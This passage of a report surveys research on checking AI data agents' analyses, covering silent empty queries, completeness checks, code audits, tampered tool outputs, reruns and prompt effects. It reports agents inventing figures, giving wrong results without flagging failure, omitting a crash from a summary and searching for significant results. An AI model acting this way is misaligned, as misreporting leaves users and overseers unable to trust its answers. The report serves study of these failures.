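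Programs also did better in other tests on OOLONG-synth. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares methods that use GPT-5 on 199 questions, with inputs of up to 4 million tokens. Giving the model the full text scored 59.22%, a recursive language model scored 64.38%, and a coding agent scored 71.75%. Four of the 13 input lengths exceed GPT-5's context window, so the full-text score partly reflects inputs that the model could not have read in full.

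Pham and colleagues found that the advantage depends heavily on the task. Besides OOLONG-synth, they tested GPT-5.6-sol on tasks of their own. One gives the model documents about roughly 160 people and asks for everyone who meets several conditions (always five people). Another gives it 700 memos and asks for the 15 that contradict the rest. Only the exact list counts as correct.

| Method | OOLONG-synth | Find the five people | Find the 15 memos |
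|---|---|---|---|
| Reading directly | 64% | 58% | 44% |
| Recursive language model | 78% | 44% | 92% |
| OpenCode (coding agent) | 74% | 56% | 10% |
| mini-swe-agent (coding agent) | 86% | 42% | 100% |
| ReAct (agent with similarity search) | 70% | 32% | 6% |

On the memo task, mini-swe-agent collected the facts into a table and wrote a script that checked every claim against it. The similarity search often returned related memos but not the combination that revealed a contradiction. On the people task, every method did worse than direct reading. The documents include many people who meet all but one of the conditions, so a wrong list might include someone who does not qualify rather than omit someone who does. The scores do not distinguish between these errors.

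Programs that call models can also make redundant calls, return answers in broken formats and use enormous numbers of tokens. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) warns of these problems after rerunning some of the recursive experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2.

### Queries that silently return no rows

A loop over every row processes no data if the query that fetched the rows returned none. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, studied this problem in commercial data services that agents can query. They sent four nearly identical requests to a service for finding people by job and company, and the service reported success each time.

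| Seniority requested | Company size requested | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | none | 160,884 |

The service did not recognise "vice_president" and returned nothing. It uses a comma to write a range of 51 to 200 employees, and when the range was written with a hyphen, it ignored the filter and returned people from companies of every size. Li and colleagues consider the ignored filter more dangerous, because an empty result at least looks odd.

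Twelve models then tried to use such services for ordinary requests. One service accepted 18 department names, but its documentation gave only "executive" as an example. The models failed to choose an accepted name in all 88 attempts. When Li and colleagues added the full list of names to the machine-readable description of the service, none of 89 attempts failed. The problem was therefore mostly the documentation, since even a better model could not have guessed that the service's term for information security staff was "it".

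Li and colleagues ran the whole process from question to answer 192 times to see what users would be told. In 94 of these runs, the final query returned no rows. The model had tried another value in 11 of the 94, but none of those attempts returned any rows. An appendix meant to list every retry lists only seven. To find the security staff, models tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec".

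The paper's headline rates are percentages of the 94 empty results. In 41% of these (about 39 runs, or about 20% of all 192), the answer was that no such people existed, and in 26 runs this was stated without hedging. In 12% (about 11 runs, or about 6% of all runs), the answer contained an invented figure. None of these percentages shows how often such errors occur in everyday use, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that the services would misinterpret, along with some control requests that they would interpret correctly.

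Most answers to the empty results were hedged, for example by suggesting that the filter might be wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not support the idea that agents blindly report false negatives. Behaviour also varied a lot between models. One model produced most of the invented figures, in eight runs. In nine of its ten runs with misunderstood requests, another model denied that the people existed, and it never hedged.

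Some of these errors are easy to spot. Few readers would believe the answer "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies," but a manager might well believe that no southern customers have overdue invoices. An invented figure is even harder to spot. After the service returned nothing, one model gave the plausible answer that 5 to 7 million people work in engineering at US companies.

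A model can also avoid an empty result by changing the question. One car service's documentation listed only "used" and "new" as conditions, although the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and got plausible lists of the wrong cars.

The services were not a random sample, and the authors are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to access the services. Still, anyone can follow their advice to rerun a query without its filter when it returns no rows. If rows then appear, the filter removed them, and someone can check whether it used the right term.

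### Why completeness is hard to certify

To certify that nothing is missing, a checker needs to know, independently of the analysis, what should be there. Accountants do this with control totals. The seven customers in the manager's table have a total revenue of 580. A correct analysis uses 540 of that and excludes 40, from the inactive customer F and the trial account G. If the model skips D, the used and excluded revenues add up to only 430, which is short by D's revenue of 150.

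This check takes little work, and a program can run it every time. But it works only if the total of 580 comes from the original ledger. If D was never entered in the ledger, the control total will also be 430, and the check will pass. The checker would then need another source, such as signed contracts or bank receipts, which may also be incomplete.

Telling the model the total also does not ensure that it counts correctly. The OOLONG prompts include the number of texts in the list, so a model could check that its category counts add up to that number, but many answers were still wrong.

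Documents are harder to check than tables because nobody knows in advance how many relevant facts they contain. A company may know that it has 5,000 customer emails but not how many of them complain about billing. *DataMosaic* (Zhang et al.) gives the example of a medical report whose table leaves out an important finding from a scan. Counting empty cells will not reveal the omission because the whole row is missing, and someone has to understand the scan to know that the table needs it.

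Their own design includes a component called the Thinker, which judges whether the retrieved information is sufficient. It may check, for instance, whether the information adequately covers the question's main entities. For the manager's question, those could be North and South, and both would still be present if D were missing. Zhang and colleagues list "completeness certificates", proofs that a system has extracted all the data relevant to a task, as an open problem. They suggest probabilistic logic as one approach but do not provide a method.

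Testers can estimate how much a system misses by adding, say, 50 made-up billing complaints to a copy of the emails and counting how many it finds. If it finds all 50, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of complaints like those. The estimate does not cover complaints unlike the made-up ones, such as a sarcastic thank-you note or a photograph of an invoice with one line circled.

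## Audits of the computations behind agents' answers

A data agent that runs code leaves a record that reviewers can inspect, including its queries, intermediate tables and any error messages. Researchers who inspected such records found many programs that ran without errors but computed the wrong thing.

### Silent errors in 580 failed runs

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited DS-STAR, an agent that analyses the files it receives and repeatedly checks its plan against the results of its code. The agent attempted 1,054 tasks from the benchmarks KramaBench (large collections of mixed files), DA-Code (general data science) and DABStep (financial data). It scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure.

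DS-STAR delivered no result on 84 tasks, so a user would know to try something else. Of the about 970 results it did deliver, 41.8% were silent errors. Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error one main category. The examples below apply their categories to the customer table.

| Category | Share of delivered results | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | Leaving in trial account G |
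| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | Joining two tables in a way that drops customer D |
| Wrong calculation, wrong output, or fabricated or unsupported data | 11.8% together | Adding revenues instead of averaging them |

One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent's code merged the two five-row tables without specifying which rows belonged together. Such a merge returns every combination, so the result had 5 × 5 = 25 rows, and only five of them could pair entries of the same rank. The software gave no error because people sometimes want every combination, such as every shirt in every size. Someone who saw all 25 rows would probably notice the problem. But if a later step had added up one of the columns, the reader would have seen only the total, which would have been five times too large.

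In another run, the agent used an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both tables. This dropped one year that had no match. A chart of the remaining years could look normal, but counting the years before and after the join would reveal the gap.

DS-STAR's own checks missed all 405 errors. Yan and colleagues had some incentive to report a high count, because they were presenting a competing system, RADAR, which made 289 silent errors on the same tasks. But the zero scores came from the benchmarks, so their judgement affected only how they classified the failures. The audit covered only one underlying model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A different model might not help much, because DS-STAR's score on KramaBench rose only from 0.484 to 0.530 with GPT-5.6 Luna, while human experts scored 0.768.

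### How much a clean run is worth

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* measures how often programs that run also produce correct results. In this 2026 benchmark, coding agents had to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Four conditions varied the metadata the agents received and their opportunities to retry.

| Condition | Programs that ran | Silently wrong | Wrong filters |
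|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 46 (64.8%) | 39 |
| B | 69 | 23 (33.3%) | 4 |
| C (retry with diagnostics) | 90 | 21 (23.3%) | 2 |
| D (retry without diagnostics) | 87 | 18 (20.7%) | 3 |

Wrong filters nearly vanished between conditions A and B, before any retries, which suggests that better descriptions of the data prevented them. Most of the remaining errors were tables of the wrong shape or figures in the wrong unit. Even in the best condition, one program in five ran but gave a wrong answer.

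Retries helped with crashes. In condition C, 20 programs failed and the agent received diagnostics. All 20 then ran, and 14 gave exactly the right figures. The other six had failed visibly before, but now gave normal-looking results that did not match the official statistics. Diagnostics made little difference, since 10 of the 15 programs that agents rewrote without diagnostics in condition D also gave exactly the right figures. A program that runs with the wrong filter produces no error message, so it never triggers a retry.

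### Correct answers with invalid traces

Yan and colleagues began with runs that had scored zero, so they could not find right answers that came from wrong computations. Dutta and Moharir looked for these with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark in which models write SQL queries for fairly large databases. They gave the model three different instructions:

- Write the query directly.
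- Write a short summary of the operations, then the query.
- Fill in a structured contract that lists the tables, filters, grouping and calculation, then write the query.

They counted an answer as correct if the query returned the same rows as a human-written reference query. A separate program then compared the parts of the two queries, such as joins, filters, groupings and sort orders. It marked the trace invalid if it found a serious mismatch, or if the query did not match the model's own contract.

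| Instruction | Correct answers | Correct with an invalid trace | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 31.5–76.9% |
| Summary first | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 36.4–79.3% |
| Contract first | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 25.6–67.2% |

The intervals are wide and overlap, so the results do not show that a contract helps. Accuracy was low partly because of the deliberately simple setup, in which 51 of the 300 queries did not run.

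The shares also do not measure how often the computation was wrong, because the checking program can reject a valid alternative query. Suppose the reference query for the manager's question keeps accounts marked "paying", and the model's query removes accounts marked "trial". If those are the only two types, both queries always select the same accounts, but a program that compares filters may still report a mismatch. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their count mixes wrong computations with ones their program could not confirm, and they did not have people separate the two.

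There are also signs of errors in the other direction. With the query-only instruction, 39 traces passed the check, but 30 of them belonged to answers that were counted as wrong. A query that performs the same operations as the reference on the same database should return the same rows. The checking program may therefore have overlooked some differences, such as a wrong value in a filter, or the comparison of results may have rejected acceptable answers. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) warns that a different column order can make a valid query fail such a comparison.

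The reference queries can be wrong, so a trace that differs from its reference may still be correct. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites an annotation error rate of 52.8% for BIRD Mini-Dev.

Other ways of judging queries have similar problems. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that lacked a required instruction to remove duplicates but passed a comparison of results because the test database contained no duplicates. An alternative method, in which a model looked for cases where two queries would give different results, wrongly rejected about 32% of correct queries. Comparing results did even worse on correct queries, accepting only 36.0% of them on one of the two database platforms. The queries in that test call an AI model as one of their steps, so their output can vary, which probably explains some of the rejections.

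The missing instruction to remove duplicates and the earlier Behçet disease query show that correct answers with invalid traces do occur. How often they occur is still unknown. A company would find it even harder to measure the rate for its own agent, because it lacks reference queries for users' questions and often has no fixed copy of the database to run them on, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out.

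### Faulty plans and faulty code

Ma and colleagues studied why agents give wrong answers on their Data Agent Benchmark. Its 104 questions require information from at least two databases, which often store the same identifier in different forms or hold relevant facts that must be extracted from text. The best of the three agents in the main test, running on GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly on average. This figure slightly overstates accuracy because the scoring accepts a response that contains the right answer along with wrong information, such as a list of all the qualifying books plus three that don't qualify.

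Two of the researchers read 30 failed runs on a dataset of book reviews and defined the failure types. GPT-5 then labelled 196 runs with wrong answers, and the researchers repeated the labelling with GPT-5.4.

| Failure | GPT-5's labels | GPT-5.4's labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | 57% | 44% | Taking part of an ISBN as the publication year |
| Faulty plan | 31% | 42% | Reading at most 200 reviews when the question covers all of them |
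| Wrong data | 11% | 13% | Looking for a book's language in the wrong column |
| No attempt | 1% | 1% | Refusing without using any tool |

In the ISBN example, the agent had to group books by decade. Its code looked for any four digits starting with 19 or 20 and took the smallest match as the year. For a book from 2004, this gave 1932, which came from the middle of the ISBN. In a set of cancer records, another agent searched for "MALE" to find male patients and also matched every "FEMALE". Both programs ran normally, and a reviewer could have found either mistake by looking at a few rows of the extracted data.

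The distinction between a faulty plan and a faulty implementation is unclear. One agent, asked to find the average rating for each decade, averaged the books' average ratings instead of the individual ratings. If one book has a single rating of 5 and another has 99 ratings that average 3, the average of the two books' averages is 4.0, but the average of all 100 ratings is 3.02. Ma and colleagues classify this as a faulty plan, but their instructions to the labelling model list a very similar error, dividing by the number of entities instead of the number of records, under faulty implementation. This overlap may be one reason why GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 classified the failures so differently. When one of the researchers reviewed 30 of GPT-5's labels, 20 matched exactly, three matched in part and seven did not match.

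The two models agreed that agents rarely failed by choosing the wrong table or column. Wrong scope or selection was the largest category in the DS-STAR audit, but that category probably covers different errors. Yan and colleagues would classify leaving in trial account G as an error of scope, while Ma and colleagues would classify it as a faulty plan, because the agent chose the right table but omitted an operation that the user had requested.

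The distinction still matters because it affects what a reviewer must see to catch an error. A manager who reads "I averaged each book's average rating" can object without knowing any code. But "I extracted the publication year from the book details" sounds fine, and only the code or the extracted years would show that the year came from an ISBN.

### Accurate records of false tool output

Reading the code is not enough to verify an answer if the tool that runs the code returns a false result. For their benchmark ToxicBench, Tao and Yin secretly changed what agents' tools returned. In one task, the true result was a change of −0.145 in the treatment group, but the altered output attributed that change to the control group. A range check would not have caught the error because the number was plausible. One agent repeated the false result, while another reread the original rows and corrected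 it.

Models differed a lot in how readily they accepted such output. The table covers 34 numerical tasks run with the same agent software. Of the runs in which altered output reached the agent, the last column gives the share in which the agent adopted the false conclusion without checking it or remarking on anything odd.

| Model | Success with true output | Success with altered output | Accepted without question |
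|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 32% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100% | 38% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 68% | 26% |

Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which later tool results could be false too. In 101 of them, the agent made a fresh check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had also returned altered output. A smaller experiment supports the view that false evidence misled the agents, rather than that they ignored their checks. Agents that reviewed a false first result got the right answer in 47 of 48 attempts when the new evidence was true, and in none of 48 when all the relevant values were false.

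An auditor can be fooled in the same way. The trace of such a run would contain a sensible query, a false result and a conclusion that follows from that result, so an auditor who only read the trace would find nothing wrong. Rerunning the query on the original table would give a different result.

ToxicBench cannot measure how often real tools return false output, because Tao and Yin planted the faults in tables of 3 to 12 rows. But the commercial data services that Li and colleagues studied mislead agents without any tampering. In a wider test of services from 27 companies, all 111 malformed requests that broke a rule the service had published in machine-readable form produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 requests failed without an error.

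### Incidents in a system in daily use

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Most had little to do with data analysis, but one job resembled it closely. Every night, the assistant searched about 290 notes for common themes and sent its owner a digest. One night it went wrong as follows:

1. Text from a web page contained an invalid character, which cut short a request to a language model.
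2. The server rejected the request with an error, "HTTP Error 400".
3. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel that the next program read for findings.
4. That program stored the error messages as if they were findings from the notes.
5. A model looked for themes in the stored text and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis was invented.
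6. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

No test failed and no alarm went off, but the stored findings were error messages, so anyone who opened the file would have seen the problem immediately. The most important fix was a single change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

In another incident, a weekly review job failed to get a response from its model and filled the review with leftover headings. The program still recorded in its status file that a model had written the review, because it did so on every run. Wu also found that 67 automatic checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to catch and seeing the check still pass.

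The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, the operating system had blocked a backup. The diagnostic tools also lacked permission, so they returned empty output, which the software recorded as normal. An agent makes much the same mistake when it queries for a type of customer, gets no rows, and takes that as proof that none exist.

Wu roughly estimates that people found about 70% of the problems by reading the assistant's output and noticing that something was off. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none of them, partly because Wu included only incidents that went unnoticed for a time. The list therefore leaves out anything the tests caught early, as well as failures that nobody has discovered yet. Wu and an AI model that had helped build the system classified the incidents, without independent reviewers. A log from one system can document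 each step by which an error message became a fluent false report, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

### Whether agents mention the problems

When an agent runs code, errors can be found in the record of its work, but the answer doesn't necessarily show them. Anyone who opened the record could see the 25-row table and the year 1932, but the user received an ordinary answer. An agent can alert the user to a problem by mentioning it in the answer.

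In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman tested how agents prepare data for analysis, using tasks that contain hidden hazards. In one task, a file lists the companies in the S&P 500 share index on each date, with all of a day's companies in a single cell. An agent that took only the first company from each cell would produce a tidy table that followed one stock instead of the whole index. Chen and Arifuzzaman scored whether the data were right separately from whether the agent mentioned the relevant hazards.

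Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 74% of the hazards in an ordinary loop, and 90% when it had to plan before starting and check the result afterwards. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 85% in the ordinary loop. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that agents often omit hazards because they aren't instructed to report them. That is plausible for Haiku, but two weaker models did not benefit from the same procedure. Scoring also relied on keywords, so an agent could get credit for using the right word without understanding the problem.

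The two Claude models noticed some types of hazard far more often than others. In the ordinary loop, they missed only one of 38 problems with units of measurement, but they failed to mention 36 of 37 mismatches between the format described in the documentation and the one in the file. A user who reads a careful note about units might reasonably assume that the agent had also compared the file with its documentation.

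## Repeated runs and comparison with known results

A manager who doesn't want to read an agent's code can check its answer by running the analysis again to see whether the answer changes. They can also compare the answer with a result they already trust, such as last year's audited figure.

Repetition works well against mistakes that vary from run to run. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of dropping customer D, independently of the other runs. The majority of three runs is then wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of nine runs about 2%. Like the earlier formula for accumulating errors, this calculation assumes independence, so it doesn't apply to a mistake the model makes every time, such as leaving in trial account G.

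### A clinical analysis run 27 times

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, tried both checks on a published study of 7,802 eyes with wet macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The original researchers had released their data and analysis script, which supplied reference answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the data with one of three instructions:

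- Propose research questions.
- Take three outcome definitions, write an analysis plan and carry it out.
- Carry out a plan that the researchers had written.

It worked in three modes. Chat is an ordinary conversation, Code writes and runs programs on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom to choose its own methods. Running each combination in three separate sessions gave 27 runs. Eighteen of them involved an analysis, and 17 of those finished.

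The first outcome was the time until vision in an eye reached at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The reference analysis included 5,978 eyes. When the model wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs included only 5,794 (all six Chat and Code runs and one of the three Cowork runs). Their code used a strict inequality (such as "more than" instead of "at least"), which excluded 184 eyes. A majority vote among the nine runs would therefore have chosen the wrong number.

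The model was partly guessing, because its instructions did not specify the boundary. With the researchers' more explicit plan, seven of the eight finished runs had 5,978 eyes. (The paper's text gives this number for all eight, but its table lists 5,809 for one.) However, all eight made a different mistake by including the number of injections in the regression formula, even though the plan excluded it and explained why.

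When Wu and colleagues asked Claude about the study without attaching any files, it correctly gave the published figure of 5,978. But its summaries of the analysis reported 5,794, the figure its code had produced. This is good evidence that Claude actually ran the analysis, but it also means that Claude did not use a known result to check its work.

### Matching some of the reference figures

The table compares four runs with the reference on the first outcome. The hazard ratio describes how initial vision affects the rate at which eyes reach 70 letters. A ratio of 1.434 means the rate is about 43% higher for every five extra letters an eye could read at the start. Concordance measures how well the model predicts which of two eyes will reach 70 letters first. A concordance of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

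| Run | Eyes | Hazard ratio | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Chat, own plan, second run | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter | 0.749 |
| Cowork, own plan, second run | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| Code, researchers' plan, second run | 5,978 | 1.436 | 0.753 |
| Cowork, researchers' plan, second run | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |

The Chat run's ratio is correct, but it looks wrong because it is for one letter. For five letters, it is 1.075⁵, or about 1.44. This run therefore matched the reference on two of the three figures, even though it analysed the wrong set of eyes. The Code run matched on all three, within rounding or nearly so, although its formula included the injections.

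A trusted answer can also be flawed. Wu and colleagues later ran tests showing that several variables in the reference analysis violated an assumption of the statistical model. The original script also did not account for the fact that two eyes can belong to the same patient. An agent that matched the reference would have reproduced both problems.

### From extra rows to a reversed conclusion

The last run in the table went wrong as follows:

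1. The agent wrote its program in Python, whereas the reference script used R.
2. The program divided each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row per interval, so that the number of injections could change over time. It cut the intervals too finely and produced 83,088 rows instead of 35,949.
3. The extra rows inflated the concordance from 0.749 to 0.867, which would look like a better model to anyone who didn't know the reference.
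4. In the analysis of the second outcome, how long an eye kept its vision at 70 letters or above, the hazard ratio pointed in the wrong direction.
5. The written summary reported that eyes with better initial vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time.

Wu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the faulty implementation, and say that nobody could have detected it without expert review of the code. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because an eye doctor might well have questioned the conclusion, and no other run reported a concordance near 0.867. Repeated runs would have helped here, whereas they made the figure of 5,794 look more trustworthy.

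### What the clinical runs got right

The median times were almost identical in all 17 finished runs. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 to 2.04 years, and the medians for the other two outcomes were 0.54 years and 8.65 to 8.66 years. A median can stay nearly the same when 184 eyes are missing, so a reader interested only in these figures could have relied on any of the runs with little error.

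The summaries also matched the code's logs in nearly every run. In one exception, a Chat run's script crashed and the summary gave the results of a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. Wu and colleagues rated eight of the 17 narrative summaries satisfactory on all their criteria. Seven had minor issues, and two contained clinically meaningful errors. One error was the "paradoxical" finding, and the other was a claim that one drug was superior on an outcome where the original study had found no difference.

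Most of the problems therefore began in the code, not the writing. The study tested one model on one dataset that people had already cleaned, with three repeats per condition, so its error rates may not apply elsewhere.

### Reruns that disagree

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) reports 480 runs of a more ordinary task. Six models had to combine 12 years of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, identify reappointments, and test whether the reappointment rate depended on the number of appointments. Each combination of model, prompt and temperature ran ten times.

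Identical settings sometimes gave different results, even at temperature zero, which should remove most of the randomness. The differences arose mainly during data preparation. For example, sorting the records differently changed which appointment counted as a person's first. The estimated slopes varied in size and sign, although the relationship was not statistically significant in most runs. The models could not look at their results and revise the code, so a data agent might have done better.

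A stricter test than rerunning the same model is to have a second model rebuild the analysis from its description. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, set this up in three steps:

1. An "analyst" model receives a task D and writes a workflow W (the steps of the analysis) and code C.
2. An "inspector" model receives W and minimal context such as file names, but not C, and writes its own code C′.
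3. The workflow counts as reproducible if C and C′ produce the same result.

This tests whether the description is complete. A description such as "Remove unusual values and average the rest" would probably fail, because the two models might disagree about what is unusual. Across 1,032 tasks and five models, reproducibility correlated with accuracy, and asking for a workflow that someone else could follow improved results. Easy tasks could explain part of the correlation, because a model is more likely to get them right and to describe its analysis fully.

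A workflow could be reproducible even if it omits the step of excluding trial accounts. Zeng and colleagues therefore have a human analyst judge whether the workflow makes sense, which is easier than reading code.

### Many AI analysts on one dataset

Human experts also disagree about the same data. In a 2018 experiment, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Researchers have now repeated this kind of experiment with AI agents, which cost far less than teams of academics.

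Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a large American share fund and asked, among other things, whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6%. Both measures are legitimate, and the choice between them explained 95% of the variation in the agents' answers to that question.

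Agreement between runs can be misleading. In a smaller test with OpenAI's Codex, 34 of 35 agents measured "volume" by counting shares, so their answers were much closer together than those of the Claude agents. Someone who ran only Codex would have seen near-unanimity on a question that depends on how "volume" is defined. All 150 Claude agents also chose the same basic estimation method, and none chose one that 58% of human teams had used, though the wording of the instructions may partly explain that.

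Letting the agents review one another did not reduce the spread in their estimates. Showing them the five top-rated reports made many estimates converge, but Gao and Xiao think the agents were mostly imitating. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the one about referees. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, but on a question about television news and political views, some acceptable runs still found a positive effect and others a negative one. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected about a third. This narrowed the range of answers but did not remove the disagreement.

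### Simulated data with a known answer

When analysts disagree about real data, nobody can be sure who is right. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) avoided this problem by simulating monthly investment returns. Agents saw 700 months of returns and eight possible predictors, and had to say whether a model they built would forecast better than the historical average. In 110 of the datasets, none of the predictors was related to the returns.

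For many of these 110 datasets, the agents still claimed that they could beat the average. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 34%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra for 44% and the older open model Qwen3-32B for 35%. A conventional statistical test gave a false positive for 8%.

Liu also ran each agent three times on 20 of the datasets without a signal. Opus reached the same conclusion in all three runs on 80% of them. If its false positive rate on those 20 was also about 34%, the runs must often have agreed on a false finding. The 20% of datasets with mixed conclusions had at most two false positives in three runs, so they account for at most about 13 of the 34 percentage points. The remaining points, at least 21, would have to come from datasets on which all three runs were wrong.

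Liu then added one sentence to the agents' instructions, telling them to claim success only if they would reject the null hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% significance level after allowing for everything they had tried.

| Agent | False positives, without the sentence | False positives, with it | Real signals found, without the sentence | Real signals found, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
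| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

For this comparison, Liu reran Sol and Terra without the sentence, so their figures differ slightly from the earlier ones. The sentence nearly eliminated false findings, but Sol and Terra also stopped finding most of the real ones. A user who sees only "no, the returns are not predictable" can't tell how much evidence the agent required.

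### Wording that changes the finding

Users influence the answer even when they don't mean to set a standard of evidence. In another of Liu's experiments, the instructions sometimes included a sentence about earlier research. The share of datasets for which Opus claimed that its model would work was 32% after it read that success was very unlikely, 46% with no such sentence, and 61% after it read that earlier research had found a real signal. Terra's figures, in the same order, were 34%, 68% and 87%.

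Bertran's team found that encouraging the agents to search for supporting results made a large difference, while describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical prompt and the one that pushed hardest for confirmation. The auditor rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, but some of the effect remained among those it accepted.

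Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an agent an opinion can be enough to change the result it reports. They had agents analyse data on questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating an opinion and told it to be rigorous. Agents with opposing opinions tended to report opposing effects. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views, and a smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

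The difference between the two studies may come from the amount of searching. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 statistical models and choose one to report, which gave it many chances to find a result that suited its side. The two sides' estimates were nearly identical at first and diverged over ten rounds. Reviewers found little to object to because each reported analysis was reasonable on its own. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses, and a majority of three human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40.

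Miao and colleagues propose reporting an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable way of analysing the same data would give a result at least as extreme. If only two of 100 reasonable analyses found an effect as large as the reported one, the m-value would be about 0.02, and a reader would have reason to suspect that the reported analysis was chosen for its result. The estimate depends on agents finding a fair range of analyses, which they may not do, as when 150 agents all chose the same method.

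Prompt wording can change how a model interprets results even when the calculation is already finished. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model fixed summaries of statistical results and collected 480 interpretations. When the data showed a clear effect and the prompt demanded brutal criticism, an AI judge found that 97% of responses got the main finding wrong by treating the real effect as suspect, compared with none under a neutral prompt.

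When the study was too small to settle the question and the prompt asked for signs of significance, the judge marked 100% of responses wrong. Most of these responses said too confidently that there was no effect, rather than inventing one. Harsh criticism of the same small study led to errors in 70% of responses. But when another variable clearly explained the apparent effect, none of the 120 responses got the finding wrong, whatever the prompt.

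These prompts were extreme. The harsh one told the model to look only for weaknesses, so it is not so surprising that it found some. A manager who writes "be honest" faces less risk of error, since that wording caused errors only with the small study, in 13% of responses. Balani and Panda also describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which coding agents refused direct requests for significant results but searched for them when the request was framed as a way of reporting uncertainty.

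### Checking a random sample

Comparing a model's answers with trusted ones is most practical when the model makes thousands of similar small decisions, such as whether each customer email is a complaint. A person can produce the trusted answers by labelling a random sample of the emails.

Suppose the person reads 300 randomly chosen emails and agrees with the model on 285. The estimated accuracy is 285 / 300 = 95%. The usual 95% margin of error is

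1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) ≈ 0.025

so the accuracy is 95%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on whether the company has 10,000 emails or 10 million.

*Using LLMs in Data Journalism Can Be Trustworthy*, a guide from IRE, an association of investigative journalists, recommends this method. In its example, a newspaper used Claude Haiku 4.5 to find posts about race among 65,918 posts from Elon Musk's account. A hand check of 400 posts found an accuracy of 93%, again with a margin of about 2.5 points. IRE advises changing the prompt or the model if the accuracy is too low. It is safer to draw a new sample after such changes, because a prompt adjusted to fit the first 400 posts may do less well on the rest.

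The method works because each checked label is evidence about the unchecked ones. A single total, such as an agent's figure for the revenue of 100,000 customers, offers nothing comparable to sample. If the trace lists the customers, someone could check whether the agent handled 300 randomly chosen ones correctly, and that would probably reveal a filter that wrongly excluded a tenth of all customers. But leaving out just one customer with very large revenue could also change the total, and the sample would have only a 0.3% chance of including that customer.

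A model can label most items correctly and still produce a wrong count. Suppose 500 of 10,000 emails are complaints, and the model mislabels 5% of the complaints and 5% of the other emails. It counts 475 real complaints and 475 false ones, for a total of 950. The model has labeled 95% of the emails correctly, but its count is almost double the true number.

### Wrong conclusions from mostly correct labels

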